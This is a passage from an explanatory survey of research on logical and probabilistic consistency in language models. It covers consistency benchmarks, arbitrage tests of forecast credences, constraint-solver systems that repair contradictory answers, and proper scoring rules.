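Most of the models above have successors, but the problem remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. If its errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all of its answers right only 89% of the time even if it needed just four, so most of the drop again comes from requiring several correct answers at once.

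The same five models scored 100% when they had to solve each problem only once in four attempts, rather than every time, so they could solve the problems but not reliably. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score when every attempt had to succeed was 18.6%.

Two features of the test limit what its results show about beliefs. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the questions, though easy for people, are not a random sample of easy questions. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. A model that miscounts mugs on one try may simply have misread the picture. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

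*LogiConBench*, by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), is at the other extreme. A program generates between two and five statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", and works out which combinations of true and false are possible. In the hardest task, the model has to list every combination that is possible. With five statements there are 32 combinations to check, and one omission makes the whole answer wrong.

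GPT-5 did best, with an average of 34% after seeing three worked examples. It got 51% of the three-statement problems exactly right but only 16% of the five-statement ones. Grok 4 Fast came second with an average of about 12%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen3-235B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Mixtral 8x7B. On the easier task of judging whether one given combination is contradictory, the leading models scored 85% to 95%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast also score above 95% on older benchmarks, including Kassner and colleagues' BeliefBank.

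The 34% measures how well GPT-5 can reason about consistency, not how often it contradicts itself. A person can hold compatible beliefs about birds without being able to list all 32 combinations of five statements about them.

### Credences that allow a guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar ran the most thorough test of credences, with 15 models and 365,100 requests. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 different events, such as "between −1 and 1 standard deviations", and asked about each event in a separate session.

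The models were:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, and the open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B
- **Others:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 3.2

The average arbitrage profit, the amount someone could be sure of winning by betting against a model's credences, ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, so at least one of Mistral's credences would have to change by about 20 percentage points on an average stock-day. For GPT-OSS-120B, the change would be about 0.2 percentage points, which is still 40 times more than rounding could explain.

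The models' accuracy barely varied. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence, but only 32 in accuracy. This is partly because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, so even an excellent forecaster couldn't do much better than the others, whereas anyone can make 14 credences coherent. The models that were more coherent also tended to be more accurate.

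### How the questions change the result

Andrews and Sarkar ran their follow-up experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, partly because early tests had suggested it was unusually coherent. Other models may respond differently.

Asking about linked events made the model less coherent. When the researchers showed it two stocks and added questions about both at once, such as whether both returns would fall in the lowest range, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test. Because adding questions can never lower the profit, they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related. In the more closely linked sets, some events added up exactly to another event. The profit was higher in those sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for one stock over two days.

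Distant forecasts were also less coherent. The average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080 for a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, more than three times as high as for the next day. Nobody can score those distant forecasts for accuracy yet.

Irrelevant remarks had the largest effects. The researchers added one of seven short notes to the question, and most made the answers significantly less coherent, in some cases about tenfold. The worst were a remark that the user felt optimistic and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that a phone battery was at 70%, had a significant effect.

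A small shift towards the user's number would increase the arbitrage profit tenfold. Suppose the model would normally give an event a credence of 0.3 and its opposite 0.7. If the user's guess of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the credences become 0.34 and 0.70. They now add up to 1.04, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual level. The user wouldn't notice the inconsistency, because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

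Relevant information could do harm too. Adding a news headline about the company greatly increased the profit, and so did telling the model to start by counting how often past returns fell in each range. When the researchers supplied the counts themselves, the profit fell.

Asking about an event and its opposite in the same request also reduced the profit. Pairing less closely related events increased it, so asking two questions at once was not enough to reduce it. Asking about all 14 events together reduced the profit almost to zero. The model can evidently produce coherent credences for these events when asked about them together, but it doesn't when asked about them separately.

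Averaging repeated answers helped only a little because the model gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions, which left little random variation to remove. Random variation is the baseline for judging incoherence in credences, as independent errors are for yes/no questions, and the incoherence here clearly exceeds that baseline.

### Tests of the probability rules

Li and colleagues also found that Jev's incoherence was well above what random variation would produce. Of their 160 items, each with three possible labels, 100 were about whether one sentence implies another and 60 were about medical research. Jev's average error on the negation rule was 0.064, compared with 0.122 for Qwen3.8-27B when it wrote its probabilities down and 0.293 when the researchers used its token probabilities.

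The two models also differed in how much their errors depended on their confidence. Jev's average error was 0.142 when its credence in a label was within 0.2 of 0.5, but only 0.018 when its credence was close to 0 or 1. Qwen's token probabilities were almost as incoherent when the model was confident as when it was unsure, so relying only on its most confident answers would avoid few of its contradictions. For the label meaning that one sentence implies another, Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the label applying and 0.42 for its not applying, which sum to 0.53 instead of 1.

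Jev's credences also depended on the format of the question. Its credence in a label differed by 0.09 on average depending on whether Li and colleagues asked about that label alone or asked Jev to choose among all three. Jev's credences in the choice format always add up to 1, so a test that used only that format would miss the problem.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tests pre-trained models on negation, mutual exclusivity and agreement between paraphrases. These models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. In one example, "alcohol" should be a plausible next word after "When driving, it is not safe to drink", but not if the word "not" is removed.

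A token's probability depends on how many other words could come next, so it can't be read directly as a credence. For example, SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, gives "airplane" a probability of only about 0.5% as the ending of a sentence about what a computer is not, even though that ending makes the sentence true. Richardson and colleagues therefore raised each probability according to how many plausible continuations there were. They also corrected the scores for chance, so that random answers would score 0 and a perfect score is 1. Current pre-trained models did poorly, and on some constraints the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

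Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct, so a model could be inconsistent without being inaccurate. They then checked whether the model's choice still held after the text continued. Further training on code and mathematics improved this kind of consistency, but the same models made more logical errors.

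## How does a constraint solver repair a model's answers?

A constraint solver takes a model's answers and the constraints that link them, then finds the true/false labels that fit both as well as possible. The model stays unchanged. The solver sits in a separate layer that stores the answers, revises some of them and passes the revised versions to the user.

Systems that work this way differ mostly in where their constraints come from. BeliefBank (2021) used hand-selected rules, ConCoRD (2022) estimated constraints with an entailment model, and REFLEX (2023) generated them with the language model itself.

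### Finding the cheapest repair

In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues store each answer as a claim, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence in that answer. An entry might be "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. Each constraint also has a weight, so every possible set of labels has a cost:

cost = total weight of the constraints that the labels break + total weight of the model's answers that the labels overturn

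If a model has contradicted itself, no set of labels can agree with all of its answers and satisfy all of the constraints. The solver therefore looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty for the answers and constraints they violate. This is a weighted maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, the solver only checks whether any set of labels meets every condition.

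Macaw, for example, answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for both "plant" and "tree", and 0.6 for "vertebrate". Suppose also that the constraint that a tree is a plant has a weight of 0.8, and the constraint that a plant is not a vertebrate has a weight of 1.0.

| Answers changed to "false" | What this breaks or overturns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | "A plant is not a vertebrate" (1.0) | 1.0 |
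| Vertebrate | The "vertebrate" answer (0.6) | 0.6 |
| Plant | The "plant" answer (0.9) and "a tree is a plant" (0.8) | 1.7 |
| Plant and tree | The "plant" and "tree" answers (0.9 each) | 1.8 |

The other four combinations have penalties of at least 1.5, so the solver changes "vertebrate" to false. It would do the same if Macaw's confidence in "vertebrate" were 0.95, because changing "plant" to false would also break the rule about trees, which raises the penalty to 1.7. Comparing only the two conflicting answers would instead reject "plant", whose confidence is 0.9. The solver can therefore keep a well-supported answer even when it conflicts with one that the model gave more confidently.

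The solver can also leave a contradiction in place. If the rule that plants aren't vertebrates had a weight of only 0.5, keeping all three answers would incur a penalty of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for changing "vertebrate". The weights therefore determine how readily the solver changes the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues tuned them on a separate set of labelled facts about other animals and plants, so their method needed the right answers to some similar questions, though not to the ones it was repairing.

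Some MaxSAT problems take impractically long to solve, but the ones that come up in repairing a model's answers are usually small. Mitchell and colleagues, who later worked with the same data, report an average solving time of less than 4 milliseconds per question. They found only one batch that the solver couldn't handle efficiently.

### Using earlier answers as context

BeliefBank's other mechanism is feedback, which adds some of the stored answers to the context of a new question. Its purpose is to prevent contradictions, whereas an auditor keeps sessions separate so that contradictions will show.

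Kassner and colleagues use the constraints to choose three earlier answers to include with each question. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would conflict strongly with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates to include. The stored answers may be wrong. When the context included the false statement "a poodle is not a mammal", Macaw changed its answer about whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

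### The BeliefBank experiment

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 true or false statements about 85 animals and plants. They took most of their 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and removed the incorrect ones by hand. The questions arrived in ten batches, and after each batch the solver reconsidered every answer given so far.

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true claims that get a "yes"). Macaw's recall was about 98%, but its precision was only about 54% because it also accepted many false claims, including "a poodle is a bathroom".

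| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver produced most of the improvement, and feedback added less than a point of F1. The solver's F1 rose from 72.3 after the first batch to 85.8 after the last, probably because more constraints applied with each new answer.

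Feedback improved accuracy even when the researchers chose the earlier answers at random from those about the same animal or plant. F1 reached 77.8, but consistency stayed at 72.3, so choosing answers that might conflict with the new one mattered much more for consistency than for accuracy. In another version, they collected all of Macaw's original answers, then asked every question again with the most relevant answers as context. F1 was only 74.5, even though each question could draw on the answers to all the others. Kassner and colleagues attribute the difference to uncorrected errors in the original answers. When the questions arrived in batches, feedback had already improved many of the answers that later questions drew on.

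Two features of the experiment favoured the solver. First, Macaw's errors were mostly false "yes" answers, the kind that mutual-exclusion rules catch. Second, people labelled only the facts that no other fact implied, and Kassner and colleagues derived the remaining labels from the constraints. If a rule was wrong about some animal, the repair and the answer key could share the error, and a wrong answer would count as correct. The solver's 16.5-point gain may therefore overstate how much accuracy improved.

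### How weak rules outweigh a strong one

The solver also turned some correct answers into false ones. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and several rules weakly linked such features to cats. Many of these rules were backward, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or…".

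Suppose Macaw labels "a rat is a cat" false with a weight of 0.9, and the rule that cats are felines has a weight of 0.8. Macaw also labels "a rat is a feline" false, so changing the first answer to true would also break the rule, for a total penalty of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If keeping the first answer breaks five backward rules with a weight of 0.3 each, the penalty is 1.5, and the solver keeps it. With a sixth such rule, the penalty for keeping it rises to 1.8, so the solver changes the answer to true.

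Kassner and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to the number of constraints and their weights. This is because adding up penalties treats every rule as separate evidence. Tails, fur and four legs usually occur together in mammals, so six rules about such features provide little more evidence than one, but the solver counts all six in full.

### Constraints from an entailment model

A fixed list of rules covers only the subjects it was written for. Kassner and colleagues quote an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. BeliefBank's rules about animals and plants wouldn't have caught these contradictions.

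Mitchell and colleagues' ConCoRD estimates constraints as they are needed. It collects the model's most likely answers to each question and their probabilities, and a small additional model turns each question and answer into a sentence. An entailment model then predicts whether one sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the other. ConCoRD discards predictions below a confidence threshold, and a MaxSAT solver selects one answer to each question.

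In one of the paper's examples, the language model must name the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia. Its most likely answer for both is Tbilisi. The entailment model detects that these answers contradict each other, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the language model's second choice.

The solver's choice depends on a factor graph, which represents a score for a whole set of answers as a product of smaller scores, called factors. Each chosen answer contributes one factor, and so does each relation that the answers break:

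score = product of (p / (1 − p))^β over the chosen answers × product of (1 − r)^(1 − β) over the broken relations

Here p is the model's probability for an answer, and r is the entailment model's confidence in a relation. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so finding the highest score becomes a MaxSAT problem. The parameter β runs from 0 to 1 and trades off the model's confidence against the relations. At 1, the solver keeps the model's original answers, and at 0 it considers only the relations.

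Suppose the model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 as the capital of Afghanistan, and is so sure of its answer about Georgia that this answer won't change. The entailment model is 90% confident that choosing Tbilisi for Afghanistan contradicts the answer about Georgia. If β is 0.5, Tbilisi contributes (0.55/0.45)^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.35 to the score and Kabul contributes (0.45/0.55)^0.5 = 0.90, so the solver picks Kabul. If β is 0.9, Tbilisi contributes 0.95 and Kabul 0.83, so the solver picks Tbilisi and the contradiction remains.

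Mitchell and colleagues chose β using questions with known answers. The best value was 0.75 for Macaw-Large and 0.80 for the bigger and more accurate Macaw-3B. For two models that answer questions about pictures, the best values were 0.21 and 0.40. A setting that works well for one model and task may therefore work poorly for another.

### Why the hand-written rules did worse

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions, and also ran their solver with the hand-written constraints in place of the estimated ones.

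| Model and source of constraints | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, no repair | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-Large, hand-written | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-Large, entailment model | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-3B, no repair | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B, hand-written | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Macaw-3B, entailment model | 0.931 | 0.947 |

(Macaw-Large starts almost 14 points higher here than in the original experiment, so the final scores in the two papers aren't directly comparable.)

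The estimated constraints led to more accurate answers than the fixed list did for both models, which surprised Mitchell and colleagues. They suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better than holding rigidly to a fixed list. Exceptions to the fixed list's rules can't explain much of the gap in accuracy, because the answer key follows largely from those same rules.

A more likely explanation is that an entailment model can compare any two answers about an animal, including pairs that no hand-written rule connects. It also gives each relation its own confidence, so the solver can discard the doubtful ones.

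For Macaw-Large, the hand-written rules gave slightly higher consistency despite the lower F1. The consistency score counts only violations of those rules, which favors a solver that uses them. A solver can also satisfy a rule by changing a correct answer rather than the incorrect one, for instance by denying that a poodle is a dog instead of accepting that it is a mammal.

Mitchell and colleagues noticed a related problem with claims that imply many others. Suppose "X is a bird" implies 20 other claims, and the model wrongly denies three of them. Accepting that X is a bird breaks three relations, but denying it breaks none, so the solver may reject the claim even though the model got 17 of its consequences right. They added a correction that gives a higher score when a claim and its consequence are both accepted than when the relation holds only because the claim is rejected. For Macaw-3B,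 the correction raised F1 from 0.886 to 0.931. Without it, ConCoRD would have scored lower than hand-written rules, which reached 0.905, so the ranking depends partly on how the solver uses the constraints.

Even with the correction, ConCoRD made 277 bad changes to Macaw-3B's answers and 723 good ones, so more than a quarter of its changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The answers available to the solver also limit how accurate a repair can be. For the questions about pictures, ConCoRD chose between each model's two most likely answers. It raised LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and ViLT's from 78.4% to 80.4%. Always choosing the better of the two would have given 82.4% for LXMERT and 88.2% for ViLT.

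ConCoRD is also limited because it compares sentences only in pairs. Macaw's three answers about sparrows are contradictory only when taken together. Someone who thought that some birds have no feet could consistently accept that a sparrow is a bird and deny that it has feet. To find a conflict between those two answers, the entailment model has to rely on having learned in training that birds have feet.

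### Constraints from the model itself

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that handles constraints involving several claims and gets them from the language model whose answers it repairs. That model is Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model that can generate reasons for a claim and judge them.

REFLEX begins with the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. For each one, Entailer generates a set of sentences that together might imply it. Entailer then judges whether each sentence is true and whether the set does imply the answer. REFLEX repeats this for the new sentences, up to five levels deep. It also adds the negation of each sentence, with a constraint that exactly one of the two is true, and another constraint that favours exactly one answer to the question. The resulting belief graph has an average of more than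 350 sentences and 80 constraints per question. A MaxSAT solver then finds the repair with the lowest total penalty.

One question asks what happens when someone heats ice. Entailer at first rejected the correct answer, that this will leave a puddle. But it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two claims together imply the answer. It also rejected the claim that heating ice will *not* leave a puddle. The solver changed the answer's label from false to true because this resolved the conflicts with the smallest total penalty.

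An earlier system, Maieutic Prompting, also applied MaxSAT to model-generated explanations. According to Kassner and colleagues, unlike REFLEX, it didn't check whether the model accepted the rules in those explanations when asked about them directly.

They tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, mostly about science:

| Questions | Consistency without REFLEX | Consistency with REFLEX | Accuracy without REFLEX | Accuracy with REFLEX |
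|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy barely changed. These consistency scores measure agreement with rules that Entailer itself generated and accepted, so a false rule counts as much as a true one. The simplest constraints, those on negation, also accounted for much of the improvement. On a development set, consistency was 96.1% when the solver used all the constraints. It fell to 93.8% when the researchers withheld the generated rules, and to 90.4% when they withheld the negation constraints.

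Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, Entailer hadn't generated a rule needed to reach the right answer. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because the graph didn't include the fact that people have two lungs. In about another 30%, the solver failed to correct one of Entailer's false beliefs. For example, Entailer assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver changed a correct answer about deltas to a false one.

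False rules accounted for about 10% of the errors. In one case, Entailer inferred that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Other causes included ambiguous sentences and questions with more than one valid answer.

### Comparing the sources of constraints

| Source | Main advantage | Typical errors |
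|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (BeliefBank) | People can check every rule in advance | Gaps in coverage, exceptions to rules, and many weak rules adding up |
| Entailment model (ConCoRD) | Works on new subjects without a list | Misjudged relations, and conflicts among three or more claims that no pair reveals |
| The same language model (REFLEX) | Can produce rules with several conditions on any subject | Missing rules, and false rules that match the model's own misconceptions |

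The sources also differ in how independent their errors are of the model's. If a model wrongly classifies river deltas as reservoirs, a person writing rules about deltas probably won't make the same mistake, but a rule from the model may well repeat it. The solver will then treat the mistake as support for a wrong answer. This could help explain why REFLEX improved accuracy so much less than BeliefBank and ConCoRD, although the models and questions also differed.

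A separate entailment model is more independent, but choosing one is difficult. Mitchell and colleagues tried three and found that the best one depended on the task. With Macaw-3B on the BeliefBank questions, F1 ranged from 0.892 to 0.931 depending on the entailment model. They couldn't identify what made a model suit a particular task, so an auditor would have to test several against known answers.

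### Repair with newer models

Later systems still repair answers outside the model, but they often replace the weighted compromise with a simpler rule, such as deleting as few claims as possible.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, take the constraints from a text that the model has read, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms. The model answers each question about the text with "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown", then translates its answer into formal logic. A solver checks whether the answers so far are consistent with one another and with the text. If they aren't, the solver identifies a group of answers that conflict, and the model tries again. After two failed attempts, the system records "unknown".

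For DeepSeek-R1, this raised the share of fully consistent question sets from 56% to 94%, and accuracy from 80% to 85%. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question gave slightly higher accuracy, 86%, but only 63% of the sets were consistent. The vote is taken separately for each question, so the winning answers can contradict each other.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek-R1's accuracy before repair as 68%. The translation into logic also introduces errors. It was correct in about 93% of the cases the researchers checked. Finally, a model could avoid every contradiction by always answering "unknown", since that commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed roughly constant, so this doesn't explain their results.

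This method is also less useful for studying what a model believes. The constraints come from a text with definite answers, and a solver given the whole text in formal logic could derive those answers without the model. The test therefore measures how well the model reasons from the text.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents QXR, a system that uses no explicit constraints. QXR asks a language model whether a whole group of claims can be true together, which can reveal conflicts that checking claims in pairs would miss.

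When a group is inconsistent, QXR splits it in two and tests each half. If one half is inconsistent, the search continues there. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from each, so QXR includes all of one half in its tests while narrowing down the other. It ends with a conflict that would disappear if any one of its claims were removed. QXR then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict it has found.

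He and colleagues compared this with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. On sets of about 28 claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept when asked directly and 97% with QXR. On another dataset, FEVER, it kept 98% when asked directly, and QXR made the result slightly worse. On conflicting passages from retrieved documents, QXR raised F1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. QXR seems most useful when a model can tell that something is wrong but can't locate the conflict.

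These scores don't show that QXR keeps the true claims, because He et al. accept any of the smallest possible repairs. If two claims conflict, deleting the true one can score as well as deleting the false one. QXR also gives every claim the same weight, whereas BeliefBank uses the model's confidence to choose between conflicting claims. He et al. suggest adding weights to QXR.

Unlike the systems above, some methods change the model itself by training it on repaired answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one called REPAIR, which combines a model's noisy comparisons between pairs of items into a ranking, then adds to the training data comparisons that agree with the ranking.

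A system can also reason with contradictory answers without repairing them. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim, so one conflict would make a whole set of beliefs useless. Paraconsistent logics block this inference, so the other beliefs remain usable. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) combine such a logic with a language model in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask the model in separate requests whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it.

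Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims. When the researchers accepted a verdict only if the two responses agreed, average F1 rose by about 0.06, but this left verdicts on only about 54% of the claims. Part of that gain probably comes from skipping the harder claims.

Allen and colleagues also applied the method to 228 statements about drug safety, from which their program inferred 712 more. It found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive. The system records both sides of each contradiction so that a person can see which conclusions are in dispute, whereas a MaxSAT solver would have kept only the side with the lower penalty.

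## Do more consistent answers tend to be true?

Making a model's credences coherent always improves their total accuracy score if the constraints are true. But the improvement can be tiny, and some individual answers can get worse. More consistent models tend to be more accurate, although making a particular model more consistent often doesn't improve its accuracy much.

### Proper scoring rules

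A scoring rule gives each credence a penalty that depends on whether the claim is true. The rule is proper if people can minimise their expected penalty only by stating the credence they actually hold.

Squared error, which the Brier score averages, is a proper scoring rule. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give the example of someone with a credence of 0.6. Stating 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and stating 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between the stated credence and the outcome (1 or 0), stating 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

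### Why coherent credences score better

Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty whatever turns out to be true. Any change to a coherent set, however, raises the total penalty in at least one possible world. The proof covers every proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that the penalty never jumps when a credence changes slightly. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that a weaker condition than continuity is enough.

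In Hess and Levine's version of the result, the better credences are the coherent ones nearest to the original ones. The distance between two credences is the extra penalty someone should expect for stating one when the other is correct, which for squared error is the squared difference. Moving to the nearest coherent credences lowers the total penalty by at least the distance moved.

In the earlier example, credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A become 0.6 and 0.4.

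| Credences in A and not-A | Total penalty if A is true | Total penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The penalty falls by 0.02 in both cases, which is exactly the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1².

This works for squared error because the coherent region is convex. The total penalty is the squared distance from the model's credences to the corner of that region that represents the actual world. If the credences lie outside the region, moving them to the nearest point in it brings them closer to every corner. Dragonevskiy notes that the same argument works when someone enforces only some of the constraints, which is often all that is practical.

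### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The improvement depends on the constraints being true. Suppose an auditor treats "birds fly" as a rule without exceptions, and a model has a credence of 0.95 that a penguin is a bird and 0.1 that a penguin flies. Under the rule, the second credence must be at least as high as the first, so the nearest allowed credences are 0.525 for both. Since a penguin is in fact a bird that doesn't fly, this change raises the total penalty from 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125 to 0.475² + 0.525², or about 0.50. The rule excluded the actual world, so satisfying it moved the credences away from the truth.

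Even with true constraints, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total penalty. In the example of A and not-A, if A is true, lowering the credence in A from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the penalty for that answer from 0.09 to 0.16. The total still falls because the penalty for not-A drops from 0.25 to 0.16. If A is false, the answer about A improves and the answer about not-A gets worse. Someone who asked only about A would therefore benefit only if A were false.

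The guaranteed gain is also small when the inconsistency is small. For a claim and its negation, the gain is half the square of the difference between the sum of their probabilities and 1. Correcting an error of 0.064, Jev's average, lowers the total penalty by only 0.002.

A lower penalty doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a credence of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. The nearest coherent credences are 0.45 for both. Moving to them lowers the total penalty from 0.625 to 0.605, but the model now rates the claim as more likely false than true in both wordings instead of one. When Dragonevskiy moved a small Qwen model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

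### Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy for forecasters built on eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. For each of ten types of consistency check, they used 200 groups of questions based on prediction platforms and 300 based on news articles, with a smaller sample for o1-preview. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

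The table shows how strongly the logarithmic-market score for inconsistency correlated with the Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Prediction platforms | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
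| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks may correlate with accuracy much better than others because a bad forecaster can pass the weaker ones by answering 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues point this out for the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but the strategy passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only the two conditional checks and the "but" check. In the conditional check, for example, the credence in "P and Q" should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails were also the three that correlated best with accuracy.

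General ability explains part of the correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the models' error rates on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, correlated less strongly with forecasting accuracy (0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions). Consistency therefore seems to provide some extra information about accuracy, although eight models are too few to be sure. Andrews and Sarkar later found the same tendency among 15 newer models.

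A consistency check can also become so easy that it no longer separates good forecasters from bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two tests of whether their probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event were consistent with each other.

### Does correcting the forecasts help?

A correlation across models doesn't show that making one model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a system built on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the system generates a linked question, such as its negation, and asks the model to forecast both. It treats these forecasts as prices, calculates the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for the original question. The researchers tried this with negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, and repeated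 the correction up to four times.

The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, most of all on negation, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. BeliefBank and ConCoRD did make Macaw more accurate, but they used constraints from outside the model, whereas pairing a question with its negation adds no new information.

This result is compatible with the theorem because the theorem guarantees a lower total penalty across the linked questions, while ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one of the answers. Correcting a forecast using the forecast for its negation amounts to averaging two estimates. If a model gives A a credence of 0.7 and not-A a credence of 0.5, the second answer implies 0.5 for A, so the corrected credence in A is about 0.6. Averaging may not help if one estimate is much worse than the other. Yuan and colleagues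 found such a difference in a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and a worse 0.176 on their negations. Coherent forecasts would have scored the same on both.

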